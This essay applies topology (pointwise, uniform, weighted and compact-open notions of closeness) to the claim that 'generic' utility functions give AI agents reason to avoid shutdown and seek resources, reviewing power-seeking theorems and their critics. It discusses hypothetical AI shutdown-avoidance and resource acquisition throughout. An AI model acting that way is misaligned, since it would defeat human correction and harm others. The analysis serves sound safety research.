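# How the choice of topology changes what is true of a "generic" utility function

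## Goals as points in a space, and what "generic" means

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to every outcome, where an outcome is one complete way things could turn out. An agent that has the function as its goal chooses the option with the highest expected number. People who write about the risks of advanced AI often claim that most utility functions would give a capable agent reason to avoid shutdown and gather resources. There are several ways to make "most" exact, and one comes from topology, the branch of mathematics that studies closeness. Topologists call a property generic if the things that lack it form a negligible set, in a sense that René Baire introduced in his 1899 thesis. Whether a set is negligible in that sense depends on which things count as close to each other, so a property of utility functions can be generic under one notion of closeness and hold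 for only a negligible set of them under another.

The informal claim is called instrumental convergence. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that most highly capable AI systems would have incentives to preserve themselves and amass resources. Nick Bostrom generalised the point in 2012, arguing that some intermediate aims help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Stuart Russell's illustration is that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Authors differ, however, on how many final goals the claim covers. Bostrom wrote of "a wide range of final goals". *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) takes the claim to be that most final goals make it rational to pursue the intermediate aim. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales, quoted in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), write "almost any final goal". *The Veto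 Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, claims that capable agents converge on the same sub-goals "whatever their terminal goal". An argument that establishes one of these versions may fail to establish the next.

### The argument to be tested

With "generic" in place of "most", the case for expecting dangerous goals runs in three steps:

1. A generic utility function gives its agent reason to avoid shutdown and gather resources.
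2. An AI's goal will be generic unless something makes it special.
3. So, unless something makes its goal special, expect an AI to have reason to avoid shutdown and gather resources.

Step 1 is mathematics. Once someone has fixed a space of goals and a topology on it, a proof can settle whether the step is true. Step 2 is a claim about how training, and whoever does the training, arrives at one goal rather than another in the real world. The word "generic" has to mean the same thing in both steps. Suppose that shutdown avoidance is generic under one topology and its opposite is generic under another. Two readers who apply different topologies to step 2 could then make opposite predictions about whether an AI will avoid shutdown, without either making a mathematical mistake. To get a prediction from the argument, one would have to explain why closeness in one topology, rather than the other,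 is relevant to how AIs come by their goals.

### What the existing theorems prove

Several authors have tried to turn instrumental convergence into theorems, and they make "most" exact in other ways, or not at all.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model a universe made up of separate regions. The agent spends resources to act in each region, some actions yield new resources, and its utility is the sum of what it assigns to the final state of each region. They assume that every set in the model is finite, "to avoid issues of infinite strategy spaces". Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region, and actions there recover the resources they use and yield resources that let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them. Then every optimal strategy includes resource-yielding actions in that region. A further theorem extends this to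 an agent that cares slightly about the region, provided that the gain elsewhere exceeds the most that the region could matter to it. The proofs do not measure how many goals meet these conditions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that "most agents" will have a strong incentive of this kind, but this is their interpretation of the last theorem and not part of the theorem itself.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, do define the word. They use a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. Theirs has finitely many states and actions. They take a reward function and consider every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. For example, suppose an agent that cares about its long-run average reward can end up in shutdown, in state A or in state B, and stays wherever it ends up. The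 rewards 3, 1 and 0 can be assigned to these three states in six orders. Shutdown gets the top reward in two of them, so the agent avoids shutdown in the other four. In the general theorems, if one option leads to a set of possible futures that contains a relabelled copy of the futures behind another option, then at least as many shufflings favour the first option as favour the second. This holds for any initial probability distribution over rewards, even one that puts all its weight on a single reward function, because the count runs over the shuffled versions of that distribution.

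Two qualifications in the same paper apply to steps 1 and 2. Turner and colleagues measure power as an agent's average ability to achieve its goals, and they show that the option with more power need not be optimal for most goals. In one small environment with independent, uniformly distributed rewards, the agent can move to a state with power 3/4 or one with power 2/3, and moving to the first is optimal with probability only 1/3. They also point out that counting every shuffling equally is a choice. Designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so some shufflings are more likely than others.

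Tarsney replaces the count with a probability. He assumes finitely many outcomes, at least three, with utilities between 0 and 1, so that a goal on *n* outcomes is a point in an *n*-dimensional cube. A goal is "randomly generated" if it comes from a distribution that meets three conditions: swapping utilities between outcomes leaves the probabilities unchanged, every part of the cube with positive volume has positive probability, and goals that assign every outcome the same utility have probability zero. If one option then makes available every lottery over outcomes that a second option does, and others too, an agent with a randomly generated goal is strictly more likely to choose the first. The proof uses the fact that if one lottery has higher expected utility than another under some goal, the same holds under any goal whose utilities all differ from the first goal's by less than half the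 margin, so the goals that rank the lotteries this way fill a region of positive volume.

Tarsney also shows that his three conditions on a distribution over goals don't always settle which option a random agent will probably take. Suppose there are four outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves equal odds on the other three. A second option lets it raise one outcome to probability 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that is happy with everything except one outcome gets expected utility 1 from the first option and 5/6 from the second. An agent that wants exactly one outcome gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. A distribution that satisfies all three conditions can put nearly all its weight on either kind of goal, so even with four outcomes, which option is better for "most" goals can depend on how one weighs them.

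Thorstad objects to the later steps. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state in Turner's model with a large network of harmless states, which the agent can wander among but never leave. If the network is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it, although doing so is hardly different from shutting down. One can reply that a sensible agent would value all those states alike, but then it is hard to see why anyone should count rearrangements of an agent's values. Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and nothing else above 2 will shut itself down, however many rearrangements would have led it to do something else. The rearrangements matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. But a rearrangement can be very different from the original,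 and can even make the best outcome the worst. Tarsney says he has given no argument that the goals of real AI agents will be anything close to randomly generated.

None of these works states its result for generic goals in the topological sense, and no published theorem about AI risk seems to do so for an infinite space of goals. If "generic" is meant topologically, Step 1 therefore has no existing proof to support it.

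### Open, meager and residual sets

The topological sense of "generic" needs a few definitions. They apply to points of any kind, including goals, but the examples all come from the real line, where a point is a number.

A set of real numbers is *open* if, around each of its members, it contains some small interval. The numbers strictly between 0 and 1 form an open set. Adding 1 makes the set no longer open, because every interval around 1 contains numbers greater than 1. In general, a topology specifies which sets are open, subject to a few rules (for instance, any union of open sets is open, and so is the overlap of two). A goal in an open set can change slightly in any way and remain in the set, and the topology determines which changes count as slight.

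The *closure* of a set is the set together with every point it comes arbitrarily close to, meaning that every open set around the point contains a member of the set. For example, the closure of the numbers strictly between 0 and 1 also includes 0 and 1. A set is *dense* if its closure is the whole space. The rational numbers (the fractions) are dense in the line because every interval contains one. A set is *nowhere dense* if its closure contains no non-empty open set. The whole numbers are nowhere dense in the line, and so is the set 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, whose closure adds only 0.

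A *meager* set is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets, where "countably many" means that one can list them first, second, third and so on without leaving any out. The rationals are dense but still meager, because each fraction by itself is nowhere dense and one can list all the fractions. A *residual* set is one whose complement is meager, like the irrational numbers, and a property is *generic* if the points that have it form a residual set. A property that is not generic can still be common, because many sets are neither meager nor residual. The positive numbers, for example, are not meager, and they are not residual because their complement contains the negative numbers, which are not meager either.

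The distinction between meager and residual sets is useless in a space where a set can be both. This happens when the rational numbers are the entire space. Each point is nowhere dense and there are countably many points, so the whole space is meager, and every set in it is both "almost everything" and "almost nothing". A *Baire space* is one where this can't happen, because no non-empty open set is meager. By the Baire category theorem, every complete metric space is a Baire space, including the real line. A metric space is one in which a distance defines closeness, and it is complete if every sequence whose members get arbitrarily close to each other converges to some point of the space.

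Here is the proof for the real line. Suppose countably many nowhere dense sets A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on cover some open interval. Since A₁ is nowhere dense, the interval contains a smaller closed interval that misses A₁. That one contains a still smaller closed interval that misses A₂, and so on, with each at most half as long as the last. Nested closed intervals of this kind have a point in common. That point lies in the original interval but in none of the sets, so the sets don't cover the interval. The same proof works in any complete metric space, with balls in place of intervals. Completeness guarantees the common point; among the rationals alone, the intervals could shrink toward a gap such as the square root of 2 and have no point in common.

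For step 1, the theorem guarantees two things. First, no property is both generic and negligible, so a proof that shutdown avoidance is generic rules out a proof, in the same space and topology, that its opposite is generic. Second, generic goals exist, even when we require countably many generic properties at once, because a countable union of meager sets is meager. Anyone making a claim about generic goals should first check that their space is a Baire space.

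Even in a Baire space, a residual set can have probability zero, so a generic property need not be likely. Suppose we list the rationals between 0 and 1 and put an open interval of length 1/2 around the first, 1/4 around the second, 1/8 around the third, and so on. The lengths add up to 1. We then repeat this with every interval half as long, then a quarter as long, and so on. Each round covers all the rationals with an open set, so it leaves out only a nowhere dense set. The numbers covered in every round therefore form a residual set. But the total length of the intervals shrinks toward zero from round to round, so this set has length zero, and a number picked uniformly between 0 and 1 has probability zero of being in it.

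### Why the topology makes no difference with finitely many outcomes

The distance between two goals is usually defined as the size of their difference, measured by a *norm*. A norm gives each list a size that is zero only for the zero list, doubles when the list doubles, and is never larger for a sum of two lists than their two sizes added together. One norm takes the largest absolute difference on any outcome, another adds up the absolute differences across all outcomes, and there are infinitely many others. With finitely many outcomes, all norms give the same open sets.

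To see why, write M(x) for the largest entry, ignoring signs, of a list x of *n* numbers, and let N be any other norm. The list x is a sum of *n* lists, each with a single non-zero entry, so N(x) ≤ C · M(x), where C is the sum of the N-sizes of the *n* lists that have a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else. It follows that N changes continuously as x does. The lists with M(x) = 1 form a closed and bounded set in *n* dimensions, so N has a smallest value c on that set, and c is positive because none of those lists is zero. Scaling up or down gives

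c · M(x) ≤ N(x) ≤ C · M(x) for every x.

So every ball in one norm contains a ball in the other with the same centre, and the two norms have the same open sets. A set's closure, and whether the set is nowhere dense, meager or residual, depend only on the open sets, so switching between the norms cannot change which properties are generic.

A lemma in the appendix of Turner and colleagues gives an example of a generic property. Fix two different lotteries over the outcomes. The goals that are exactly indifferent between them lie on a flat slice through the space, which contains no open set and has zero volume. A generic goal therefore ranks one lottery above the other, whichever norm is used, and a goal drawn from a distribution with a density does so with probability 1. By contrast, when there are finitely many outcomes, neither favouring shutdown nor favouring its avoidance is generic. Suppose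 there are three outcomes, the first of them shutdown, and a goal rates them 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. Every goal that differs from it by less than 0.4 on each outcome still ranks shutdown first, so the goals that favour shutdown contain an open set and are not meager. Starting from ratings of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 shows in the same way that the goals that favour avoiding shutdown are not meager either. To say that one attitude is more common, we therefore have to count goals or put a probability on them.

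Some topologies do not come from a norm. In the discrete topology, for example, every set is open, so only the empty set is meager and a property is generic only if every goal has it. But no goal is close to any other in this topology, and it is hard to think of a reason to use it for finite lists of numbers.

The proof fails when there are infinitely many outcomes. If the outcomes are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, we can compare M with a norm W that multiplies the size of a disagreement on outcome *i* by 1/2ⁱ. With *n* outcomes, M is at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ times W. That factor is 512 for ten outcomes and roughly 6 × 10²⁹ for a hundred, so two goals can be much closer under W than under M, although the two norms still have the same open sets. With infinitely many outcomes, no factor is large enough. The goal that gives 1 to outcome *i* and 0 to all the others is always at distance 1 from the all-zero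 goal under M, but its distance under W shrinks towards zero as *i* grows. This sequence of goals therefore converges to the all-zero goal under W but not under M, so the two norms no longer have the same open sets.

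## Three ways for two goals to be close

We write eᵢ for the goal in the last example, with 1 at outcome *i* and 0 everywhere else. Whether these goals approach the all-zero goal as *i* grows depends on whether we use the pointwise, uniform or weighted topology. To compare the topologies, we use the same space from here on, the set of all functions from the outcomes 0, 1, 2, ... to the interval [0, 1]. This restriction loses little generality, because we can rescale any bounded utility function to fit the interval without changing which options its agent prefers.

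### What a neighbourhood looks like

In the *pointwise topology*, we get a neighbourhood of a goal u by choosing a finite list of outcomes and a tolerance ε. The neighbourhood contains every goal that is within ε of u on each listed outcome, and a set is open if it contains such a neighbourhood around each of its members. However long the list is, goals in the neighbourhood can take any values at outcomes that aren't on it. A sequence of goals converges when its values converge at each outcome separately. The goals eᵢ converge to the all-zero goal because, at any outcome, all but one of them have the value 0.

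The *uniform topology* comes from the distance

d(u, v) = the supremum, over all i, of |u(i) − v(i)|,

where the supremum is the smallest number that no disagreement exceeds. (There may be no largest disagreement. If the disagreements run 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, the supremum is 1.) A goal at distance less than 0.01 from u stays inside a narrow band around u at every outcome, however high its number. As with the norm M earlier, the eᵢ don't converge to the all-zero goal in this topology.

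For a *weighted metric*, we choose a positive weight w(i) for each outcome and use

D(u, v) = the supremum, over all i, of w(i) · |u(i) − v(i)|,

or else the sum of the same terms. The uniform distance is the case where every weight is 1. Suppose instead that the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and take the goals at distance less than 0.01 from u, using the supremum. They have to match u to within 0.01 on outcome 0, 0.02 on outcome 1, and so on up to 0.64 on outcome 6. On outcome 7 the tolerance is 1.28, which is no restriction, since no two goals differ by more than 1. This ball therefore limits a goal's values on only seven outcomes, much as a pointwise neighbourhood would.

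All of these topologies make the space a Baire space, and one argument covers them. Suppose the goals u₁, u₂, u₃, … get arbitrarily close to each other under D, so that for each ε > 0 any two goals after some stage are at distance at most ε. Their values at outcome *i* then differ by at most ε/w(i), so these values converge to some number u(i), which lies between 0 and 1 because that interval is closed. If we fix a goal uₙ after that stage and compare it with later and later ones, we get w(i) · |uₙ(i) − u(i)| ≤ ε in the limit for every *i*, so uₙ is at distance at most ε from u. The sequence therefore converges to the goal u, which makes D complete, and the Baire category theorem applies. For the sum, the same steps work if we bound the total over the first *k* outcomes and then let *k* grow. The definition of the pointwise topology doesn't use a distance, but the theorem below supplies one.

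### Which weights give which topology

One topology is *finer* than another, and the other *coarser*, if it has all the other's open sets and possibly more. When both come from distances there is a simple test, which appears as a lemma in ETSU's *Section 20. The Metric Topology*, a set of lecture notes from East Tennessee State University: the first topology is finer exactly when every ball of the second contains a ball of the first with the same centre. For the supremum version of D, the theorem on weights is this:

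- If the weights shrink to zero, D gives the pointwise topology.
- If the weights all lie between two positive numbers, D gives the uniform topology.
- If the weights grow without limit, D gives a topology strictly finer than the uniform one.

In the first case, where the weights shrink to zero, the weighted and pointwise topologies have the same open sets. A ball of radius ε around u contains a pointwise neighbourhood of u. Only finitely many outcomes have a weight of ε/2 or more, and on the rest the weighted disagreement is below ε/2, because two goals never differ by more than 1. So if W is the largest weight, the ball contains every goal within ε/(2W) of u on those finitely many outcomes. Conversely, a pointwise neighbourhood of u with tolerance ε contains a ball around u. If m is the smallest weight on the neighbourhood's list of outcomes, any goal at distance less than mε from u differs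 from u by less than ε on every listed outcome. ETSU gives this equivalence for the weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, with utilities that can be any real numbers and disagreements capped at 1.

No other weights give the pointwise topology. If the weights don't shrink to zero, infinitely many of them exceed some positive number c, and the corresponding eᵢ are all at least c away from the all-zero goal. The sum version requires a slightly stronger condition, that the weights have a finite total. The weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on shrink to zero but have an infinite total. With these weights, the goals that give 1 to every outcome from *n* to 3*n*, and 0 to the others, converge pointwise to the all-zero goal as *n* grows, but their weighted sums never fall below 1.

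If the weights all lie between positive numbers c and C, then c · d(u, v) ≤ D(u, v) ≤ C · d(u, v), so every ball under one distance contains a ball under the other with the same center. The same is true of any two norms on finite lists of numbers.

When the weights grow without limit, only finitely many lie below any given level, so there is a smallest weight, c. Then D(u, v) ≥ c · d(u, v), and by the test D gives a finer topology than d. It is strictly finer because the goals that give every outcome the same value 1/n converge uniformly to the all-zero goal, but under D each of them is infinitely far from it, since the weighted disagreements w(i)/n have no upper bound. (Counting every distance above 1 as 1 removes the infinite distances without affecting any small ball or the proof of completeness.) With weights 1, 2, 3 and so on, a ball of radius 0.01 requires agreement to within 0.0001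 on outcome 99 and to within 0.00000001 on outcome 999,999.

The *m-topology* is finer still, because a neighbourhood can set any positive tolerance at each outcome, however fast the tolerances shrink. Dey, Acharyya and Mandal (2026), in *A special kind of topology on C(X)*, compare it with several other topologies on real-valued functions. For numbered outcomes, they find that the pointwise topology is strictly coarser than the uniform one, which is strictly coarser than the m-topology. They also study topologies whose neighbourhoods restrict a function on an infinite set of outcomes, up to some chosen size. These add nothing new when the outcomes are 0, 1, 2, ..., because even the smallest infinite size is enough to include every outcome. Mixed weights do give a topology between the pointwise and uniform ones. For example, weights of 1 on even outcomes and 1/2ⁱ on odd ones require uniform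 closeness on the even outcomes and pointwise closeness on the odd ones.

### Two goals compared

Let the reference goal assign 0 to every outcome. Goal A differs from it only at outcome 100, by 1. Goal B differs from it by 0.01 at every outcome from 1 on. Both agree with the reference at outcome 0, so the weight on that outcome makes no difference.

| Distance from the reference | Goal A | Goal B | Topology |
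|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 0.01 | uniform |
| Sum, weights 1/2ⁱ | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 0.01 | pointwise |
| Sum, weights 0.99ⁱ | 0.37 | 0.99 | pointwise |
| Supremum, weights 0.99ⁱ | 0.37 | 0.0099 | pointwise |
| Supremum, weights i + 1 | 101 | infinite | finer than uniform |

Under the uniform distance, A is a hundred times as far from the reference as B. If the distance is instead the sum of the differences at each outcome, weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on from outcome 1, A's distance is 1/2¹⁰⁰ and B's is still 0.01, so B is about 10²⁸ times as far from the reference as A.

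We can't infer the topology from a ranking like this, though. The two rows with weights 0.99ⁱ give the same topology but rank A and B in opposite orders. A topology determines which sequences of goals converge, and a single pair of distances doesn't show that. We can compare topologies by replacing A with a sequence in which the one large disagreement moves to higher and higher outcomes, and B with a sequence in which the small disagreement everywhere shrinks to zero. In the pointwise topology, both sequences converge to the reference goal. In the uniform topology, only the second does. With weights that grow without limit, neither does.

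### What the weights could stand for

Time discounting is one natural source of weights. Suppose that in outcome *i* a project is completed in year *i*, and that an agent discounts the future by 1% a year. If v(i) is the value the agent would place on the completion when it happens, its value now is 0.99ⁱ · v(i). The uniform distance between two such agents' discounted values equals the weighted distance between their undiscounted values, with weights 0.99ⁱ. Any positive discount rate makes the weights shrink to zero and so gives the pointwise topology on undiscounted values, while a rate of zero gives the uniform topology. But a utility function on complete outcomes normally already includes any discounting, so applying these weights to it would count the discount twice.

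The weight w(i) could also be the probability that outcome *i* occurs during an AI's training. The weighted sum is then the average disagreement between two goals over the training data. Probabilities add up to 1, so they must shrink to zero, and if they are all positive, the result is the pointwise topology. Researchers measure errors this way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a language model against a reward model, a learned stand-in for people's preferences. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds the effect of the reward model's errors in terms of its error on the distribution it was trained on and how far the language model's outputs depart from that distribution. The bound assumes that the language model never produces an output that has probability zero under the training distribution.

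Without an assumption like that, some weights may be zero. Two goals that differ only on outcomes with zero weight are at distance zero, so the topology can't separate them, and the theorem on weights no longer applies. This matters for arguments about AI risk because an AI's permanent escape from human control presumably doesn't occur in training, so a distance with these weights would leave out any disagreement between goals about it.

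How much the choice of weights matters in practice is partly an empirical question. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) proposes a distance called EPIC, which compares two reward functions under a chosen distribution over the transitions an agent might make. The experiments took this distribution from an agent acting at random, from an expert, and from a mixture of the two. Across these choices, the distances from the true reward to several learned reward models varied by less than a factor of two, and the ranking of the models stayed the same. Of some deliberately bad distributions, only one changed EPIC's ranking. These results are reassuring for those tasks, but A and B show that goals in general lack this stability. A small distance also doesn't mean that two goals recommend similar choices. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*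 (2024) points out that reward functions can be close in Euclidean distance and still rank an agent's policies in opposite orders.

### When outcomes can be close to each other

So far the outcomes have been separate points, with none close to any other. Economists usually study utilities over things like amounts of money or lotteries, where some outcomes are close together, and they usually require utility to vary continuously. The topology they use on such functions is the *compact-open topology*, which is defined using *compact* sets of outcomes. A set is compact if, whenever a collection of open sets covers it, finitely many of them already do. On the line, the compact sets are the closed and bounded ones. Each choice of a compact set and a tolerance gives a neighbourhood of a utility function, made up of every function that stays within that tolerance of it throughout the set.

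In *Recovering Utility*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) use the compact-open topology to study when an analyst can recover a utility function from a finite number of choices. They describe this topology as standard in mathematical economics, and as the natural one when an analyst wants utility to be jointly continuous in the thing the agent is evaluating and the preference that the function represents.

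Jindal, McCoy and Kundu (2016) prove in *The Bi-Compact-Open Topology on C(X)* that the compact-open topology coincides with the pointwise topology exactly when every compact set of outcomes is finite. A pointwise neighbourhood of a utility function restricts other functions at only finitely many outcomes, so if some compact set is infinite, a continuous function can meet those restrictions and still be far from the utility function at another outcome in the set. If the outcomes are separate points 0, 1, 2, ..., each outcome is an open set by itself. Covering an infinite set with these single-outcome sets takes infinitely many of them, so only finite sets are compact and the two topologies coincide.

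The compact-open topology is the same as the uniform one exactly when the whole set of outcomes is compact. If it is, we can use the whole set to form a neighbourhood. If it isn't, every compact set leaves out some outcome, and in any reasonably well-behaved space there is a continuous function that is 0 on the compact set and 1 at the missing outcome.

Amounts of money from zero upwards fall under neither case. A utility function might be 0 up to *n* dollars, rise to 1 at *n* + 1 dollars and stay there. As *n* grows, these functions converge to zero in the compact-open topology but not uniformly. Another might rise from 0 at zero dollars to 1 at 1/*n* of a dollar, then fall back to 0 at 2/*n* of a dollar and stay there. These functions converge to zero pointwise, but each reaches 1 somewhere between zero and two dollars, so they don't converge in the compact-open topology.

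The result about shrinking weights has a counterpart here in the *strict topology*, which *A generator approach to stochastic monotonicity and propagation of order* (2018) traces to work by Buck in 1958. This topology applies to bounded continuous functions and uses a family of weighted distances at once. *Strict continuity of the transition semigroup* (2019) includes a weight function in the family if, for each positive level, the outcomes with weights at or above that level form a compact set. For numbered outcomes, this means that the weights shrink to zero. On any set of functions with a common bound, the strict and compact-open topologies coincide. The bound is necessary because the functions that give 2ⁱ to outcome *i* and 0 to the rest converge pointwise to zero, but with weights 1/2ⁱ they all stay at distance 1 from it.

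A small change in how we describe the outcomes can turn the compact-open topology from the pointwise topology into the uniform one. Suppose we add to 0, 1, 2, ... a single limiting outcome that the numbered ones approach. Any open set around the limit contains all but finitely many of them, so the whole set is now compact and the compact-open topology is the uniform one. Continuity also rules out some goals, such as the one that alternates between 0 and 1, because a goal's values on the numbered outcomes must now converge to its value at the limit.

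## Two features of goals whose status depends on the topology

We now go back to separate outcomes 0, 1, 2, ..., with no limiting outcome, and ask whether two features of a goal are generic. The first is having a best outcome, meaning one that the goal rates at least as high as every other. Every goal has a best outcome when there are finitely many outcomes, but a goal can lack one when there are infinitely many. For example, the goal that gives outcome *i* the value i/(i + 1) has no best outcome, because its values 0, 1/2, 2/3, ... approach 1 and never reach it. We will call this the climbing goal. The second feature is rating shutdown at least as high as every other outcome. An agent with such a goal has no reason to resist shutdown.

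### Best outcomes under the uniform topology

A goal has a *clear winner* if one outcome beats every other by at least some positive margin. A clear winner is a best outcome, so it is enough to show that the goals with a clear winner form an open dense set.

The set is open. Suppose the utility of outcome *i* under u exceeds that of every other outcome by at least δ > 0, and v is within δ/4 of u at every outcome. From u to v, the utility of *i* falls by at most δ/4 and that of any other outcome rises by at most δ/4, so *i* is still best under v, by at least δ/2.

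It is also dense. Take any goal u, any ε between 0 and 1, and let s be the supremum of u's values. Some outcome *i* has u(i) ≥ s − ε/2, whether or not u has a best outcome. Now move u a fraction ε of the way towards eᵢ:

v = (1 − ε) · u + ε · eᵢ.

The values of v lie between 0 and 1, and none differs from u's by more than ε. Under v, outcome *i* beats any other outcome *j* by

ε + (1 − ε) · (u(i) − u(j)) ≥ ε − (1 − ε) · ε/2 ≥ ε/2.

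So some goal within ε of u has a clear winner. The set of goals with a best outcome is therefore residual, and the set of goals without one is nowhere dense, which is stronger than being meager.

For the climbing goal and ε = 0.01, we can use outcome 199, whose value is 0.995. The new goal assigns it 0.99505 and every other outcome less than 0.99. Every goal within 0.0025 of the new one at every outcome also ranks outcome 199 first.

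The result extends beyond numbered outcomes. Čoban, Kenderov and Revalski (1989), in *Generic well-posedness of optimization problems in topological spaces*, allow outcomes to be close to each other and consider all bounded continuous utility functions, with the uniform distance. Their condition, Tykhonov well-posedness, is stronger than having a best outcome. It requires that there be exactly one best outcome and that any sequence of outcomes whose utilities approach the supremum converge to it. Suppose the utility of money falls from 1 at zero dollars to 0 at one dollar and equals 1 − 1/x at every larger amount x. Zero dollars is the unique best outcome, but the function is not well-posed because utility also approaches 1 as the amount of money grows. For numbered outcomes, a sequence converges to *i* only if it eventually stays at *i*, so well-posedness amounts to having a clear winner.

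Čoban and colleagues prove that the well-posed goals are residual exactly when the space of outcomes has a dense subset that is complete under some metric with the same open sets. The numbered outcomes meet this condition, but the rational numbers with their usual topology do not. Any dense set of rationals is countable and has no isolated points, so it is meager in itself. By the Baire category theorem, it cannot be complete under any such metric.

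In *Generic variational principles for supinf problems with constraints*, Gaumont, Kamburova and Revalski (2026) prove a version of the 1989 theorem for a fixed function f plus a perturbation g. If f is continuous and bounded above, and the outcomes satisfy the same condition, then f + g is well-posed for a generic bounded continuous g. When f is also bounded below, this follows directly from the 1989 theorem, because adding f only shifts the space of functions. We could read f as the goal designers intended and g as the error training introduced. A generic error then leaves the AI with exactly one best outcome, but the designers may not like that outcome.

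### Best outcomes under the pointwise topology

Under the pointwise topology, a generic goal has supremum 1 and never reaches it.

For each whole number *n*, the goals that give some outcome a value above 1 − 1/n form an open set, because a goal stays in the set as long as its value at that one outcome changes little enough. The set is also dense, because a pointwise neighbourhood restricts only finitely many outcomes, so we can give an unrestricted outcome the value 1. For each outcome *i*, the goals with u(i) < 1 also form an open set, which is dense because we can lower a value of 1 by as little as we like.

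These are countably many open dense sets, so the goals that belong to all of them form a residual set. Each such goal has values above 1 − 1/n for every *n* but never takes the value 1, so it has no best outcome. The goals with a best outcome therefore form a meager set. Optimisation theorists have found similar reversals in the function spaces they study.

The proof doesn't carry over to the uniform topology because one density claim fails there. Any goal within uniform distance 0.1 of the goal that gives 1/2 to every outcome has no value above 0.6.

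For at least one simple probability distribution, a random goal matches what is generic under the pointwise topology. If the utility of each outcome is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the chance that none of the first *k* outcomes exceeds 0.999 is 0.999ᵏ, which is about 1 in 22,000 for k = 10,000 and shrinks to zero as k grows. The same holds for any threshold below 1, while the chance that a given outcome gets exactly 1 is zero. So with probability 1 the goal has no best outcome, even though having one is generic under the uniform topology.

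Even on the real line, a residual set can have probability zero, which suggests that Baire's notion of "negligible" may be too weak. For this reason, Ioffe and Lucchetti (2005), in *Generic well-posedness in minimization problems*, recommend a stricter notion, porosity. A set is porous if, for some fixed fraction, every small ball around a point of the set contains a ball with that fraction of its radius that misses the set. When the points are finite lists of numbers, porous sets have volume zero.

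The goals without a best outcome also pass this stricter test. Take a uniform ball of radius r, at most 1, around any goal, and apply the construction above with ε = 0.8r. The new goal has a clear winner with a margin of at least 0.4r, so every goal within 0.2r of it also has a clear winner. These goals all lie in the original ball, so the fraction is 1/5. The goals without a best outcome are therefore porous in the uniform distance, yet independent draws still produce such a goal with probability 1. The link between porosity and volume thus fails to hold when the list of outcomes is infinite.

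### Best outcomes when the weights grow

When the weights grow without limit, neither having a best outcome nor lacking one is a generic property of utility functions. For simplicity, we assume that every weight is at least 1.

The goals with a clear winner are open under the uniform topology, so they are open under this finer one, and there are some (e₀, for example). Because the space is a Baire space, they are not meager. For the other half, take the goal with

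u(i) = 1 − 1/w(i)

and any goal v at weighted distance less than 1/2 from it. At each outcome, v(i) differs from u(i) by less than 1/(2w(i)), so

1 − 3/(2w(i)) < v(i) < 1 − 1/(2w(i)).

The upper bound keeps every value of v below 1. The lower bound approaches 1 as the weights grow, so the supremum of v is 1 and v has no best outcome. This gives an open ball in which every goal lacks a best outcome.

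With weights 1, 2, 3 and so on, u is the climbing goal. Under the uniform topology, we gave it a clear winner by scaling its values down by 1% and then raising one of them. Now the scaling alone produces a weighted disagreement of 0.01 · j at outcome *j*, which grows without bound, so the result is infinitely far away. The smallest change that gives the climbing goal a best outcome is raising a single value to 1, which moves the goal a distance of exactly 1 whichever outcome we choose.

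### What a missing best outcome means for an agent

Suppose an agent can bring about any outcome on a finite list. If its goal has no best outcome, some outcome that isn't on the list is better than every outcome on it, so the agent would gain from having that option added. If the goal does have a best outcome, a list containing only that outcome can't be improved. The same is true if the agent can choose lotteries, because a lottery's expected utility is an average of the utilities of its outcomes and can't reach a supremum that none of them reaches.

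The claim that a generic goal makes its agent insatiable sounds like part of the case for instrumental convergence. An advocate can prove it by using the pointwise topology, but a critic who uses the uniform topology can prove that a generic goal has a point at which its agent has everything it could want.

The choice of topology affects only whether a generic goal leaves some further gain available, though, however small that gain is. By the definition of a supremum, every goal has outcomes whose values are as close to its supremum as we like. A single well-chosen option can therefore get the agent within 0.01, or 0.000001, of the supremum. This is true of all goals, so no topology can make it rare.

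Gains that small may not be worth pursuing. Suppose an agent with the climbing goal can secure outcome 999, which has a utility of 0.999. It could instead try to get more options, but with probability *p* it would fail and end up at outcome 0, which has a utility of 0. Even if success were worth the supremum of 1, the attempt would have an expected utility of 1 − *p*, so it makes sense only if *p* is below 0.001.

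This is only limited reassurance, for two reasons. An exact maximiser that faces no cost and no risk will take a gain of any size, and a gain that is tiny by the AI's measure can come with enormous harm to other people. Reaching an outcome within the margin may also require vast resources. The goal eᵢ has a best outcome, but that doesn't make it safe if outcome *i* is a galaxy full of paperclips. A reassuring result would have to name a modest list of options in advance and show that generic goals come close to their supremum on that list. No such result is available. For any finite list and any tolerance below 1, the set of goals satisfied with the list contains a nonempty pointwise open set, made up of goals that give some listed outcome nearly 1. The set of goals not satisfied with the list also contains one, made up of goals that give nearly 0 to everything on the list and nearly 1 to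 some outcome off it. Pointwise open sets are also uniformly open, so being satisfied with the list is neither meager nor residual under either topology.

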